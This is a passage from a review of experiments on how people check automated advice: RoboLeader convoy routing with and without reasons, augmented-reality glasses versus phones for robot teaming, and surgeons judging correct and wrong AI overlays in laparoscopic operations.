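| Situation awareness: perception | 1.35 | 0.10 | 3.85 |
| Situation awareness: comprehension | 11.40 | 13.15 | 11.20 |
| Situation awareness: projection | 1.90 | 3.85 | 6.15 |
| Trust, from 12 to 84 | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |

The no-reasons group accepted more than half of the wrong proposals, and the reasons group accepted about a fifth (p = 0.001). The report-age group accepted 44%, significantly more than the reasons group (p = 0.016). Of the eight people who accepted all six wrong proposals, six were in the no-reasons group.

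The reason added little information because the hazard was already on the map. It probably helped by naming the hazard next to the proposal, where participants could compare it with what the commander had said. Reasons did not simply make people more suspicious, since participants who saw them rejected only slightly more correct proposals than those who did not. By contrast, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations in general decision aids tend to make people accept more advice, whether it is right or wrong.

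The results for overall accuracy are weaker. The reasons group made 15.7 correct decisions, compared with 14.1 for the no-reasons group (p = 0.053), and its lead over the report-age group was not significant. A person who accepted every proposal would have made 12 correct decisions.

Decision times do not fit the complacency account well. They hardly differed overall, but people in the reasons group took 6.1 seconds on average to accept a wrong proposal, compared with about 8 seconds in the other groups. The researchers treat faster acceptance of wrong proposals as a sign of complacency, yet the reasons group accepted the fewest wrong proposals.

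Overall workload did not differ significantly between the groups. The report-age group reported less frustration and time pressure than the reasons group, but these differences did not pass the strict threshold the researchers set for testing six ratings. It also scored significantly higher on perception. Projection scores tended to rise with the amount of explanation (p = 0.041 for the trend). The report-age group was, on average, the best at predicting the convoy's situation, yet it accepted more than twice as many wrong proposals as the reasons group. Wright and colleagues suspect that its members watched their surroundings at the expense of other duties.

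The reasons group accepted the fewest wrong proposals but reported the lowest trust. Trust was highest in the report-age group (p = 0.029 for the difference between the two groups). The reasons group also rated RoboLeader the least usable, so a designer who relied on these ratings would have rejected the version that worked best.

In this experiment, wrongly rejecting a proposal could take the convoy past a bomb, while wrongly accepting one meant a needless detour on a road that was supposedly at least as safe. A participant who had missed or half-remembered the commander's message therefore had good reason to accept, and some of the behaviour that counted as complacency may have been caution. This doesn't explain the differences between the groups, because all three had the same instructions, but it makes the high acceptance rate in the no-reasons group less alarming.

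### When the map showed both routes

In the second experiment, 60 participants saw the hazards on both the original road and the detour. RoboLeader's reasons were therefore longer, listing each hazard and how heavily it had counted in the recommendation, such as a potential bomb (high), a potential sniper (medium) and dense fog (low). The report-age group also saw the age of each item.

| Second experiment (averages) | No reasons | Reasons | Reasons and report age |
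|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals accepted, of 6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Right proposals rejected, of 12 | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |
| Correct decisions, of 18 | 13.2 | 13.3 | 13.4 |
| Seconds per decision | 10.9 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Mental demand | 83.8 | 76.5 | 72.3 |
| Situation awareness: perception | 1.60 | 2.25 | 1.55 |
| Situation awareness: comprehension | 14.80 | 13.20 | 15.20 |
| Situation awareness: projection | 2.90 | 0.45 | 2.00 |
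| Trust, from 12 to 84 | 51.0 | 51.8 | 52.0 |

This time, the explanations made no significant difference to accuracy, wrong acceptances, situation awareness or trust. Overall workload ratings fell slightly as the explanations grew, from 67.0 to 62.8 and 61.5, but not significantly. People who saw reasons had smaller pupils (p = 0.045), which may mean that the reasons made the task a little easier. The report-age group spotted 40 targets in the camera feeds, compared with 48 in the reasons group (p = 0.052), so the extra reading may have made them miss some targets.

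The largest change was in the no-reasons group, which accepted an average of 1.00 wrong proposals, down from 3.25 in the first experiment. Wright and colleagues call this strong evidence that knowledge of the environment can reduce complacency even without explanations. But the group also rejected 31% of the right proposals, up from 7%, and its overall accuracy did not improve.

A standard measure, *d′* (d-prime), helps to distinguish being better at spotting wrong advice from being more willing to refuse advice in general. It is zero when people accept right and wrong proposals equally often, and rises as they get better at telling them apart. Calculated roughly from the group averages, *d′* for the no-reasons group was 1.4 in the first experiment and 1.5 in the second. With both routes on the map, people refused more proposals but were hardly better at choosing which to refuse. In the first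 experiment, *d′* was 2.2 for the reasons group, so the reasons there did help people tell right proposals from wrong ones.

Reasons helped in the first experiment but not in the second, possibly because the second experiment's no-reasons group accepted so few wrong proposals that there was little left to improve. The longer messages may also have been harder to check, because participants had to compare several hazards and weights, instead of one hazard, with the commander's messages.

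Chance differences between the groups may also have contributed. All participants filled in an updated version of the 1993 scale for complacency potential. In the second experiment, 15 of the 20 people in the reasons group scored high, compared with 8 of the 20 in the no-reasons group. High scorers rejected fewer wrong proposals (p = 0.008), mainly in the groups that saw reasons, so the imbalance may have hidden some benefit of giving reasons. However, scores showed no such relationship in the first experiment.

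### Does more explanation bring complacency back?

Wright and colleagues had predicted that some explanation would reduce complacency and that more would increase it again. Wrong acceptances in the first experiment followed this pattern. In the second, the report-age group accepted the most wrong proposals of the three, but its average was only 0.6 higher than that of the reasons group. The published standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval for that difference of about −0.3 to 1.5, which includes both zero and values close to the difference of 1.5 in the first experiment. The second experiment therefore neither confirms nor rules out harm from the extra detail. It does rule out that reasons helped as much as they did in the first experiment, at least where operators already know the hazards on both routes.

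Even in the first experiment, it isn't clear whether the harm came from the amount of detail or from its ambiguity. The researchers told participants what the age of a report meant but not how to use it, which they acknowledge as a limitation. A six-hour-old report of a bomb might suggest that someone had since cleared the road. A one-hour-old report might make the recommendation look well founded, even if the commander had just withdrawn the warning. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed another group that saw the same ages with clear instructions for using them.

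Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) analysed eye movements in *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* and concluded that people given no reasons were probably complacent, while those given the most detail were more likely overwhelmed. Overload does not explain the first experiment well, because the extra detail was a single number and the people who saw it reported no more workload than the others. Ambiguity seems a more likely explanation. Overload is more plausible in the second experiment, where one message could contain several hazards, weights and ages, and the drop in targets spotted is consistent with it.

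The timing evidence for complacency in the second experiment is shaky. In one analysis, the report-age group took 12.4 seconds to accept wrong proposals and 12.5 to reject them, which the researchers interpret as a sign that people were deferring to RoboLeader. In their comparison of the two experiments, the same times are given as 15.7 and 12.9 seconds. Those times suggest that people deliberated longer when they got it wrong, which the researchers elsewhere treat as evidence of honest error. They may have handled a few very slow responses differently in the two analyses. Either way, the wrong proposals people accepted are better evidence of complacency than the response times.

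Designers can most safely conclude that a short reason can help when the operator can check it. The headset at the gearbox bench might recommend a longer bolt "because the housing is 12 mm thick", and the worker could measure the housing. If the headset also showed that the thickness came from a scan four hours ago, the worker would also need to know whether parts had changed since then and when a scan was too old to use.

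### What the agent expects to happen

RoboLeader's explanations covered only part of what an agent can tell its operator. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed a model with three levels, designed to support Endsley's three levels of situation awareness:

| Level | What the agent shows | Example for a convoy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What it is doing or trying to do | "Proposed route: north road" |
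| 2 | Why | "Possible bomb on the main road" |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how sure it is | "Arrival nine minutes later; the road passes a market; one chance in five of a blockage" |

The third level is information about consequences. An operator who reads the example knows roughly what will happen if they accept the proposal, and can weigh the delay and the market against the bomb. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) still uses these levels, and its example of the third is a cleaning robot that projects its planned path.

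Level 3 covers only part of awareness of consequences. An agent can forecast the convoy's arrival time accurately without mentioning the people in the market, and a forecast doesn't determine who is accountable if one of them is hurt. The forecast can also repeat the mistake behind the proposal. If the agent has not processed the message that the main road is clear, it will predict danger there with the same confidence as before. Operators need independent information, such as the commander's messages, to catch this mistake.

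The RoboLeader experiments deliberately varied only the second level. The age of a report is close to third-level information because it bears on how certain the recommendation is, but participants had to work out the implications themselves. No group saw a forecast of what would happen on the detour. The projection questions covered the convoy's future status, not how accepting a proposal would change it. The experiments therefore can't show whether a forecast of consequences would have led people to reject more wrong proposals.

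### Later evidence on transparency

Other studies of military simulations have produced mixed results. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, which covers two other Army projects, reports that operators consistently performed better with more transparent agents. But Rajabiyazdi's meta-analysis of ten studies, from a 2023 University of Toronto thesis, did not establish that transparency improves performance on average.

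In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) ran two more experiments, in which people chose the best uncrewed vehicle for each mission using advice that was sometimes wrong. People who saw more of the system's information decided faster but were no more accurate. However, when the team combined these results with its earlier experiments on the same task, more information improved accuracy, reduced workload and increased trust. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) also found a benefit from transparency in a task with uncrewed vehicles, but none from feedback intended to calibrate people's trust.

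The pooled result is more precise than any single experiment, but it comes from one team and one kind of task. Rajabiyazdi's analysis covers more varied studies, and an average close to zero could combine some designs that help with others that do harm. The two RoboLeader experiments suggest this is possible, since similar explanations had quite different effects once the map showed more information.

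Tatasciore and colleagues also tested letting operators choose how much information to see. Participants asked for the fuller information on 41% of missions, and their decisions were no more accurate than with a fixed display. They asked for it more often when a mission seemed difficult, but not when the researchers made the decision riskier. If robot operators behave the same way, a system that shows its reasons only on request will often leave them hidden during dangerous jobs that look easy.

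## Augmented-reality glasses and the hazards they do not mark

RoboLeader's operators sat at a desk and read about hazards in text messages. People who walk around with a robot have to notice hazards themselves, often while following directions. Augmented-reality glasses look well suited to this because they draw the directions onto the scene, so the wearer doesn't have to look down at a screen. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC* (Qu, Fronk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people wearing such glasses were more aware of their surroundings than people who got equivalent information on a phone.

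Thirty people with an average age of 26 took part, 15 with each interface. Each participant searched a cluttered room with a four-legged robot while imagining being in a hazardous place such as a collapsed building. The robot moved ahead, scanning tables to find the ones where a human was needed. The participant walked to each of these and spent 30 to 60 seconds on a word-search puzzle, which stood in for rescue work. The robot kept exploring meanwhile, so participants had to keep track of it while finding their own way.

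The room measured 9.2 by 7.1 metres. Tables, chairs and boxes turned it into a small maze, and a barrier of tables stacked with boxes blocked the view between its two halves. Another table sat above a gap in the barrier, so people had to duck to get through. Ten tables held puzzle materials, but the robot picked out only five, and nobody could guess which. A researcher drove the robot along a fixed route so that everyone met the same events at the same points. Because the directions were always correct, the experiment tested whether people noticed hazards that the directions left out, not whether they would reject bad advice.

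The phone showed a map with the furniture, the participant's position and route, and the robot's position and the next 4.5 metres of its path. The glasses showed a small version of this map in the bottom right corner and also drew the information over the room. A red sphere hovered above the robot and stayed visible through obstacles, red arrows on the floor showed the robot's path, and a dashed blue line led to the next table. Neither interface had a marker for moving hazards. The phone users also wore the glasses, but only so that the researchers could track their eyes and position and ask them questions in the same way.

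Following the SAGAT method, the researchers interrupted each participant three times on the way between tables. Each time, the glasses turned white, the participant and the robot stopped, and six questions appeared. Three were about the robot and three about the surroundings, and each set had one question for each level of situation awareness.

| Interruption | Hazard | Robot | Projection question about the hazard |
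|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A remote-control car came out from behind a table and crossed the participant's path | Heading towards the participant | Will the car cross ahead of you or behind you? |
| 2 | The raised table was directly ahead | Under a table in the other half of the room | Would you need to duck? |
| 3 | A researcher walked in, looking at a phone | Close by, heading for another table | What will the person run into first? |

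Participants were asked whether the recommended route led beneath the raised table and whether they would have to duck, so these questions come close to measuring awareness of consequences.

### What the glasses improved

The groups did not differ significantly in workload, how usable they found their interface, or time spent walking (73 seconds with the glasses and 82 with the phone, p = 0.40). The clearest difference in awareness came at the first interruption, when 13 of the 15 people with glasses knew where the robot was, compared with 7 of the 15 with phones (χ² = 5.4, p = 0.02).

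Qu and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all the answers, allowing for some people doing better than others in general. Its coefficients (β) are changes in the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. At the perception level, the glasses helped significantly more with questions about the robot than with questions about the surroundings (β = 1.70, p = 0.028). This advantage had disappeared by the projection level (β = −1.99, p = 0.046). In a separate analysis of the robot questions, the glasses raised the odds of a correct perception answer roughly fourfold, but the result narrowly missed significance (β = 1.43, p = 0.065). The glasses did not reliably improve people's understanding of what the robot was doing or their ability to project what it would do next.

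The one benefit therefore rests largely on a single question. An exact test, which suits small groups better, gives a p-value of about 0.05 for the 13 and 7 correct answers. The later interruptions could not add much because, as the researchers acknowledge, it was easy to tell at the second that the robot was in the other half of the room, and at the third it was close enough to hear.

The glasses made no significant difference to participants' awareness of their surroundings at any level (all p > 0.20) or on any of the nine questions. Participants found it harder to predict what would happen with a hazard than to notice it (β = −1.22, p = 0.012). With 15 people per group, a difference on one question would be significant only if one group gave about five or six more correct answers than the other. The experiment might therefore not have detected a moderate benefit or harm from the glasses.

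People wearing the glasses felt slightly more aware of their surroundings than people using phones. They agreed less that the interface drew their attention away from the room (3.6 against 4.3 on a five-point scale, p = 0.050) and were perhaps more confident that they would notice unexpected changes (3.0 against 2.5, p = 0.09). Their answers about the hazards did not show greater awareness. The circuit-board inspectors in the cobot research were also poor judges of their own checking.

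### Where the attention went

The eye tracker recorded where 28 of the participants looked. The table shows the main shares of fixation time, the time the eye rests on one spot.

| Share of fixation time | Glasses | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| Map (in the glasses or on the phone) | 35.0% | 64.7% |
| Graphics drawn over the room | 28.3% | none shown |
| The room itself | 29.8% | 29.4% |

People wearing the AR glasses spent far less time on the map than phone users did (p < 0.001), but they looked at the other graphics instead and looked at the room no more than the phone users did (p = 0.92). On a second measure, dwell time, the room's share was 33.3% with the glasses and 39.5% with the phone, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.17).

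This finding depends on counting the graphics separately from the room. Earlier driving research suggested that people switch easily between the road and graphics attached to it, so the first analysis counted the two together. In that analysis, people wearing the AR glasses seemed to look at their surroundings much more than phone users did. Counting the two separately showed that the extra looking was at arrows, lines and symbols.

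The separate count also has a weakness, because the software recorded a glance at a graphic whenever the line of sight passed through it. Someone checking the floor under the blue line would count as looking at the line, so some of the 28.3% may have been directed at the room. But if much of it had been, people with glasses should have done better on the hazard questions, and there was no sign that they did.

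Qu and colleagues also used mediation analysis to study why the glasses had helped people locate the robot. This method separates the part of a treatment's effect that runs through an intermediate variable from the rest. Their variable was the speed of saccades, the quick jumps the eye makes between fixations. People wearing the glasses made faster saccades before the first interruption, and people with faster saccades were more likely to know where the robot was. After the researchers accounted for saccade speed, the remaining effect of the glasses was no longer significant, so they concluded that saccade speed fully explained the benefit.

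That conclusion is too strong. The glasses raised the chance of a correct answer by about 43 percentage points (a total effect of 0.428). Only 0.138 of this effect came through saccade speed, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.003 to 0.382. The remaining 0.289, about two thirds of the total, was not statistically significant (p = 0.114), but with so few participants, that doesn't mean it was zero.

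The analysis also can't show that saccade speed caused anything, because the researchers randomly assigned interfaces, not eye movements. Larger saccades are generally faster, and people reading a phone make small ones, so low speed may just be a sign of looking at a phone. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since someone who knows where the robot is may glance across the room at it. The researchers also chose saccade speed from several gaze measures that differed between the groups, and tested it on one question. That saccade speed has an effect is a reasonable hypothesis for a larger experiment.

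### Earlier evidence from helmet displays

Researchers worried about overlaid graphics long before augmented-reality glasses existed. *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS* (De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard, 2025) describes an early NASA study of head-up displays, which project instrument readings onto the pilot's view ahead. Pilots took longer to notice an aeroplane moving onto the runway when they used the display, and two of the eight never saw it.

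In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) had sixteen people, half of them military personnel, use a simulated helmet display to search for tanks, soldiers and land mines in hilly terrain shown on the walls of a room. The display showed an arrow pointing towards every tank and half of the mines, and framed the target when it came into view, but it did not mark soldiers. On a tenth of the trials, a nuclear device lay within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier. The display never marked the device, but the researchers had told participants that finding it took priority, and had made it stand out from the background more than the other targets.

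The cues greatly shortened the search for mines. But participants found the device on only 53% of trials when it lay near a marked tank, compared with 72% when it lay near an unmarked soldier (p = 0.002). Because the cues were never wrong, a participant who followed the arrow to the tank and missed the device would have made no error under the formula for team error.

The task's rules, rather than narrowed attention, may explain part of the gap. Participants could report only one object per trial, and reporting it ended the search. They found marked tanks quickly, which left less time to come across the device. This effect may matter just as much in practice, because a worker who has found the outlined part also has little reason to keep looking.

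Later experiments suggest that marking some targets may have only a small effect on how often people miss unmarked ones. *Enhancing Visual Search Performance* (Warden, 2024), a dissertation that Wickens co-supervised, reports similar searches on a desktop screen, in an AR headset and in virtual reality. In each, people missed an unmarked priority target slightly more often when the display marked a routine one. The difference was not significant even in the pooled data from about 120 people (p = 0.14). The 95% confidence interval ran from 1 percentage point fewer misses to 10 more, partly because priority targets were rare.

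Wrong cues were much more clearly harmful. Participants tended to follow them to the wrong object, and the increase in errors was large in all three experiments (d between 1.10 and 1.64).

### Surgeons who missed the unexpected

Dixon, Daly and colleagues looked for the same problem in the operating room in *Surgeons blinded by enhanced navigation* (2013). Thirty-two surgeons and trainees steered an endoscope, a thin tube with a camera, to a target in a model cadaver. For 15 of them, the display outlined structures such as the carotid arteries and optic nerves. The other 17 saw the plain camera image. Nobody had mentioned that the specimen also contained a screw and an optic nerve that hung into the sinus.

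The outlines helped people steer more accurately. But *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a review of 14 papers, reports that only one of the 15 people with outlines noticed either the screw or the nerve, compared with 12 of the 17 without them. These counts include answers to direct questions, such as whether the person had noticed a screw. Only 4 of the 32 reported anything unusual when asked in general terms. The review adds that the original paper does not specify which answer counted as noticing. Even so, the gap is too large to dismiss.

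In a follow-up with 50 people, the same team put the guidance on a second monitor for half of them. Fifteen of these 25 noticed the screw, compared with 8 of the 25 who had the guidance on the main image. An exact test gives a p-value of about 0.09, so the difference could be due to chance. Only one of the 50 noticed the nerve, which was harder to see than in the earlier study.

Another experiment in the review, by Marcus and colleagues, included a group without guidance, and nine of its ten members noticed a stray surgical clip. Four of ten noticed it with guidance on a separate screen, and two, four and four of ten noticed it with three kinds of overlay. The groups were very small, but the result suggests that following guidance takes attention wherever the guidance appears.

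In the experiment with the glasses and the phone, nobody searched the room without directions, so both interfaces may have been harmless, or both may have drawn attention away from the hazards to about the same degree.

Other tasks also compete for attention. Hults and colleagues describe an experiment in which 73 surgeons and surgical trainees watched a video of an operation. Overlays made no substantial difference to how many noticed a swab at the edge of the picture, but counting instrument movements did. Three of the 39 participants who had to count noticed the swab, compared with 16 of the 34 who only watched. This fits the gauge experiments of the 1990s, in which people missed failures mainly when they had other tasks.

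The review reserves the term *inattentional blindness* for failing to notice something fully visible and truly unexpected while attending to something else. By this standard, the people searching for tanks were not inattentionally blind, because they knew a nuclear device might appear. The people in the cluttered room had probably also begun to expect hazards after the first set of questions.

Tests of mental ability predict how well people divide their attention between things they expect. But the review cites a meta-analysis of 38 articles in which such tests hardly predicted who would notice something unexpected. Employers therefore probably can't keep workers from missing something unexpected by hiring people with good attention scores.

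### Why an unmarked place can look safe

A mark can draw the eye to one place and leave less attention for the rest. It may also give the impression that the display would have marked anything else that mattered. Someone who believes this has less reason to look at unmarked places, and missing a hazard there is an omission error.

A wearer can reasonably believe that an unmarked corner is safer. Suppose one corner in 100 hides a hazard, and the glasses mark 90% of hazards and never raise a false alarm. An unmarked corner then hides a hazard only about once in 1,000 times. But suppose the glasses detect only obstacles on the floor. A low beam is then just as likely at an unmarked corner as at any other, and a wearer who feels ten times safer there is mistaken. The wearer sees the same empty space whether the system has checked a corner and found it clear or cannot check it.

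The evidence for the first problem is better than for the second. The gaze data show that graphics attract attention, and the missed nuclear devices are consistent with this. But neither Qu and colleagues nor Yeh and colleagues report asking participants whether they assumed that unmarked places were safe, and the glasses in the cluttered room were not meant to mark hazards. To test for this assumption, researchers could compare how often people miss the same unmarked hazards when the glasses mark other hazards and when they mark none. They could also pause the task and ask participants which parts of the room the system had checked.

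### What designers can change

The kind of graphic seems to matter. *Conformal* graphics stay attached to places or objects in the world as the wearer's head moves. In the tank experiment, participants found the nuclear device more often with conformal graphics, but the improvement was significant only on trials with an unmarked soldier (p = 0.05). The aviation research that de Oliveira Faria and Gabbard review also links conformal graphics to fewer missed events. The exception is a "tunnel" drawn for the pilot to fly through, which, unlike a runway outline, does not correspond to anything outside the aircraft. The tunnel seems to increase missed events.

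The dashed blue line on the floor resembles the tunnel more than the runway outline, which may be why the graphics attracted so much attention. Qu and colleagues explain this differently, noting that the favourable results come mainly from simulators, where the same display shows both the graphics and the scene. In see-through glasses, the graphics look separate from the room. Testing both kinds of graphic in the same glasses could help decide between these explanations.

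The graphics drew more attention than intended, even though the researchers had adjusted their brightness and kept the lines still against the floor. They recommend using conformal graphics more sparingly. For example, signs at key points could replace the continuous line, leaving the wearer free to look around between them. The researchers also expect that people who train with the glasses will learn to follow the graphics from the corner of the eye. They have tested neither idea. None of the participants who wore the glasses had used such a device more than once or twice, so practice could well change the results.

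They consider the small map a workable design because people used it but looked at it much less than phone users looked at their screens. However, everyone who had the small map also had the other graphics. A third group with only the map in their glasses would have shown whether people pay more attention to the room without the other graphics.

*ARTOO-DARTU* (Fronk, Ye and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory, tests a related remedy, a headset display that makes a graphic transparent when it covers a real label or object. Software on a nearby computer finds the text and objects in the wearer's view. Thirty-four people worked with a mobile robot in a game that simulated collecting stock in a warehouse. With the fading switched on, people were 39% faster overall and 61% faster at the parts that required a clear view of the real world. The graphics about the robot sped up the work only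 when they could fade.

This experiment measured speed, not whether people noticed hazards. A graphic can also distract people from a hazard without covering it, and fading would not prevent that. Fading also would not help if the software failed to recognise a hazard, because the graphic in front of it would stay solid.

Designers could also mark the hazards themselves. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard cite two studies in which boxes around hazards such as pedestrians and braking cars made drivers less likely to overlook them. Such boxes help with hazards the system can detect, but they may strengthen the impression that everything else is clear. Shading the areas the robot has not scanned could counter that impression by letting wearers tell an unchecked corner from an empty one. None of these experiments included such shading.

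## Wrong AI overlays in robotic surgery

An AI overlay in an operating room can mark the wrong place to cut, whereas the glasses in the cluttered room never gave a wrong direction. The surgeon has to notice such an error before cutting. Morais, Godbole, Filicori and colleagues studied this problem in an experiment with images from robotic gallbladder removals, published in *Surgical Endoscopy* in 2026.

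In these operations, the surgeon sits at a console, watches a camera image from inside the abdomen, decides where to cut and steers the robot's instruments by hand. The surgeon has to free the gallbladder and cut the duct that drains it without damaging the nearby duct that carries bile from the liver. Surgeons sometimes confuse the two ducts even without AI. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2003 report that traced bile duct injuries to the mental shortcuts surgeons use to interpret what they see.

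*The surgeon in the loop* (STITCHES, 2026), a newsletter summary of the experiment, reports that 19 surgeons judged suggested incisions on 20 still frames. The suggestions were mock overlays, not the output of a working AI. The surgeons accepted 43 of 71 wrong overlays (60.6%) and 76.9% of the correct ones, and their overall accuracy was 65.4%. The summary mentions two phases without describing them and does not break down the results by surgeons' experience.

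### Did the surgeons' checking help?

The summary does not give the number of correct overlays, but it can be calculated from the percentages if accuracy means the share of overlays that surgeons rightly accepted or rightly rejected. Only one set of whole numbers then matches the rounded percentages, with surgeons accepting 123 of 160 correct overlays. In the table, the row for wrong overlays comes directly from the summary, and the rest is reconstructed from this calculation.

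| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct overlays | 123 | 37 | 160 |
| Wrong overlays | 43 | 28 | 71 |
| All overlays | 166 | 65 | 231 |

Nineteen surgeons judging 20 frames each would make 380 decisions, not 231. Some frames may have had no overlay, some surgeons may have skipped frames, or the percentages may describe only one phase. The surgeons can't all have judged the same number of wrong overlays, because 71 is not a multiple of 19. If surgeons skipped the frames they found hardest, the acceptance rates could be misleading.

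A surgeon who accepted every overlay would have been right 160 times out of 231, or 69.3% of the time. The actual surgeons were right 65.4% of the time. Their checking prevented 28 errors but created 37, because they rejected more correct overlays than wrong ones. This raised the team error from 30.7% to 34.6%.

The gap between 28 and 37 is small enough to be due to chance. It also doesn't reflect how much harm each error would do. Checking was worthwhile if accepting a wrong incision does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one (37 divided by 28). Surgeons would probably set that ratio much higher, since a damaged bile duct may need major repair, while rejecting a good suggestion often causes only a delay.

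As at the gearbox bench, more accurate advice would weaken the case for checking. If only 5% of the overlays were wrong and the surgeons still rejected correct and wrong overlays at the same rates, they would reject about 11 correct overlays for every wrong one they caught. Checking would then reduce overall harm only if a wrong incision did more than about 11 times as much harm as a needless rejection.

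The surgeons could tell correct overlays from wrong ones, but not well. Their *d′*, calculated from the two acceptance rates, was about 0.5, compared with 1.4 for the convoy operators who got no reasons from RoboLeader in the first experiment. Those operators could determine from a commander's message whether the advice was right, whereas the surgeons had to interpret an image.

The 60.6% rate is uncertain. If all 71 decisions were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 49% to 71%, but the real interval is wider because each surgeon made several decisions. The average also doesn't show whether every surgeon accepted some wrong overlays or a few surgeons accepted them all. A hospital would change the software in the first case and perhaps retrain individual surgeons in the second.

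### What a still frame leaves out

A surgeon in a live operation can pull on tissue to see what moves with it, change the camera angle, wash away blood and look for an artery's pulse. A still frame allows none of these checks, so surgeons might catch more wrong overlays in a real operation. They would also be more careful when a mistake could injure someone. But other tasks would compete for their attention, as in the gauge experiments.

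The mock overlays also limit the result because the researchers chose the errors. According to the reconstruction, about 31% of the overlays were wrong. Surgeons who noticed that many errors may have grown suspicious of the correct overlays too, which might explain why they rejected 23% of those. A working AI might be wrong less often, but its errors could cluster in images with blood, smoke or unusual anatomy. Surgeons are also least sure about those images, so the errors might be harder to catch than the ones the researchers drew.

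Accepting a wrong overlay is a commission error, but it isn't always automation bias. A surgeon who would have cut in the same wrong place without the overlay has made an ordinary mistake. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) separated the two by asking 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, once alone and once with AI. The rate of automation bias was 7%, counting only cases in which wrong advice overturned a correct first judgement. The tasks differ too much to compare this rate directly with the surgeons' 60.6%, but counting every acceptance of wrong advice as automation bias can overstate the bias.

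Aubreville also found that more experienced experts depended less on the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured the effect of experience more directly. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

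| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestion was right. Experience mattered mainly when the suggestion was wrong, and even then the most experienced radiologists read fewer than half of the mammograms correctly. A hospital that compared junior and senior staff only on cases the AI handled well would find little difference between them. Surgeons may follow the same pattern, but an experienced surgeon could investigate using instruments and a moving image, which a radiologist reading a mammogram does not have.

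Wrong advice may also be harder to reject when it comes with a good explanation. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a study in which Leon and colleagues asked surgeons to rate five language models' answers to 15 complex heart-surgery scenarios. The surgeons then saw expert answers and could revise their ratings. They changed 7.57% of ratings from positive to negative and 2.59% from negative to positive, so their first ratings were more often too generous than too harsh. Leon and colleagues concluded that the surgeons' main weakness was accepting plausible but incorrect reasoning. The models, the best of which was OpenAI's o1, are now old, but the errors that better models still make may be more plausible.

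Researchers have also planned to test working overlays in live operations. A trial registration reproduced by Syfrah describes two AI models for keyhole gallbladder removal. One colours safe areas for dissection green and unsafe areas red on a monitor in the operating room, and the surgeon can ask for it to be switched off at any time. A green patch over the bile duct would be the live equivalent of the wrong overlays in the experiment. Few surgeons have much practice at spotting such errors. In the survey *Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?* (Badaloni, Kuiper and colleagues, 2026), surgeons rated AI guidance on anatomy as highly useful, but routine use of surgical AI was still limited.

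### When the overlay marks the injured organ

Overlays can also help surgeons notice damage. In *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, Ryu, Kamada and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 150 surgeons into two equal groups and showed them five clips from real keyhole bowel operations. The operations were not robotic, but the surgeon works from a camera image, as in robotic surgery. In two clips, the operating surgeon injured a ureter, the tube that carries urine from a kidney to the bladder, and in a third, the pancreas. The other two contained no injury.

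One group saw the plain clips, and the other saw the same clips with the ureter or pancreas coloured in by EUREKA, a commercial AI system. Everyone watched each clip once, at normal speed, and clicked when they thought an injury had occurred. They then chose the type of injury from a list. They could also report an injury at the end of the clip if they weren't sure when it had happened.

| Injury | Identified at any time: overlay | Identified at any time: no overlay | Identified as it happened: overlay | Identified as it happened: no overlay |
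|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ureter, routine operation | 40.0% | 22.7% | 20.0% | 5.3% |
| Ureter, difficult operation | 50.7% | 28.0% | 18.7% | 4.0% |
| Pancreas | 77.3% | 70.7% | 32.0% | 32.0% |

The overlay significantly improved recognition of both ureter injuries (p = 0.022 and p < 0.01), but not of the pancreas injury (p = 0.35). It did not significantly change how often surgeons reported injuries in the two clips that had none. With the overlay, about half or more of the surgeons still missed each ureter injury, and only about a fifth noticed it during the 10 or 18 seconds in which it happened. Noticing it then matters most for limiting the damage. Later in the routine operation, leaking urine became visible, which could reveal the injury but came too late to prevent it.

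The overlay may have hinted at the correct answer, because in all three injury clips EUREKA coloured the organ that the surgeon had injured. A viewer who suspected an injury could pick the coloured organ from the list. In the clips without injuries, colouring an organ did not produce significantly more false reports. That is some reassurance, but it doesn't rule out better guessing in the injury clips. Ryu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the overlay improved viewers' understanding of the anatomy or only directed their attention to the right place.

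A clip in which the overlay colours the ureter but the bowel is injured would make guessing less useful. It would also test whether the overlay makes surgeons miss injuries to unmarked organs, as Dixon and colleagues' 2013 experiment suggests it might.

It isn't known how accurately EUREKA marked the organs in these clips. The researchers know of no published accuracy figures for this ureter model. A related model for hysterectomies had a Dice coefficient of about 0.51. This coefficient is twice the area shared by the AI's marking and the correct marking, divided by the sum of the two areas, so 1 is a perfect match. Thin structures such as the ureter tend to score low because a small shift in the marking removes much of the overlap. In the routine operation, the overlay did not colour the burnt section of the ureter, yet surgeons with the overlay noticed the injury more often.

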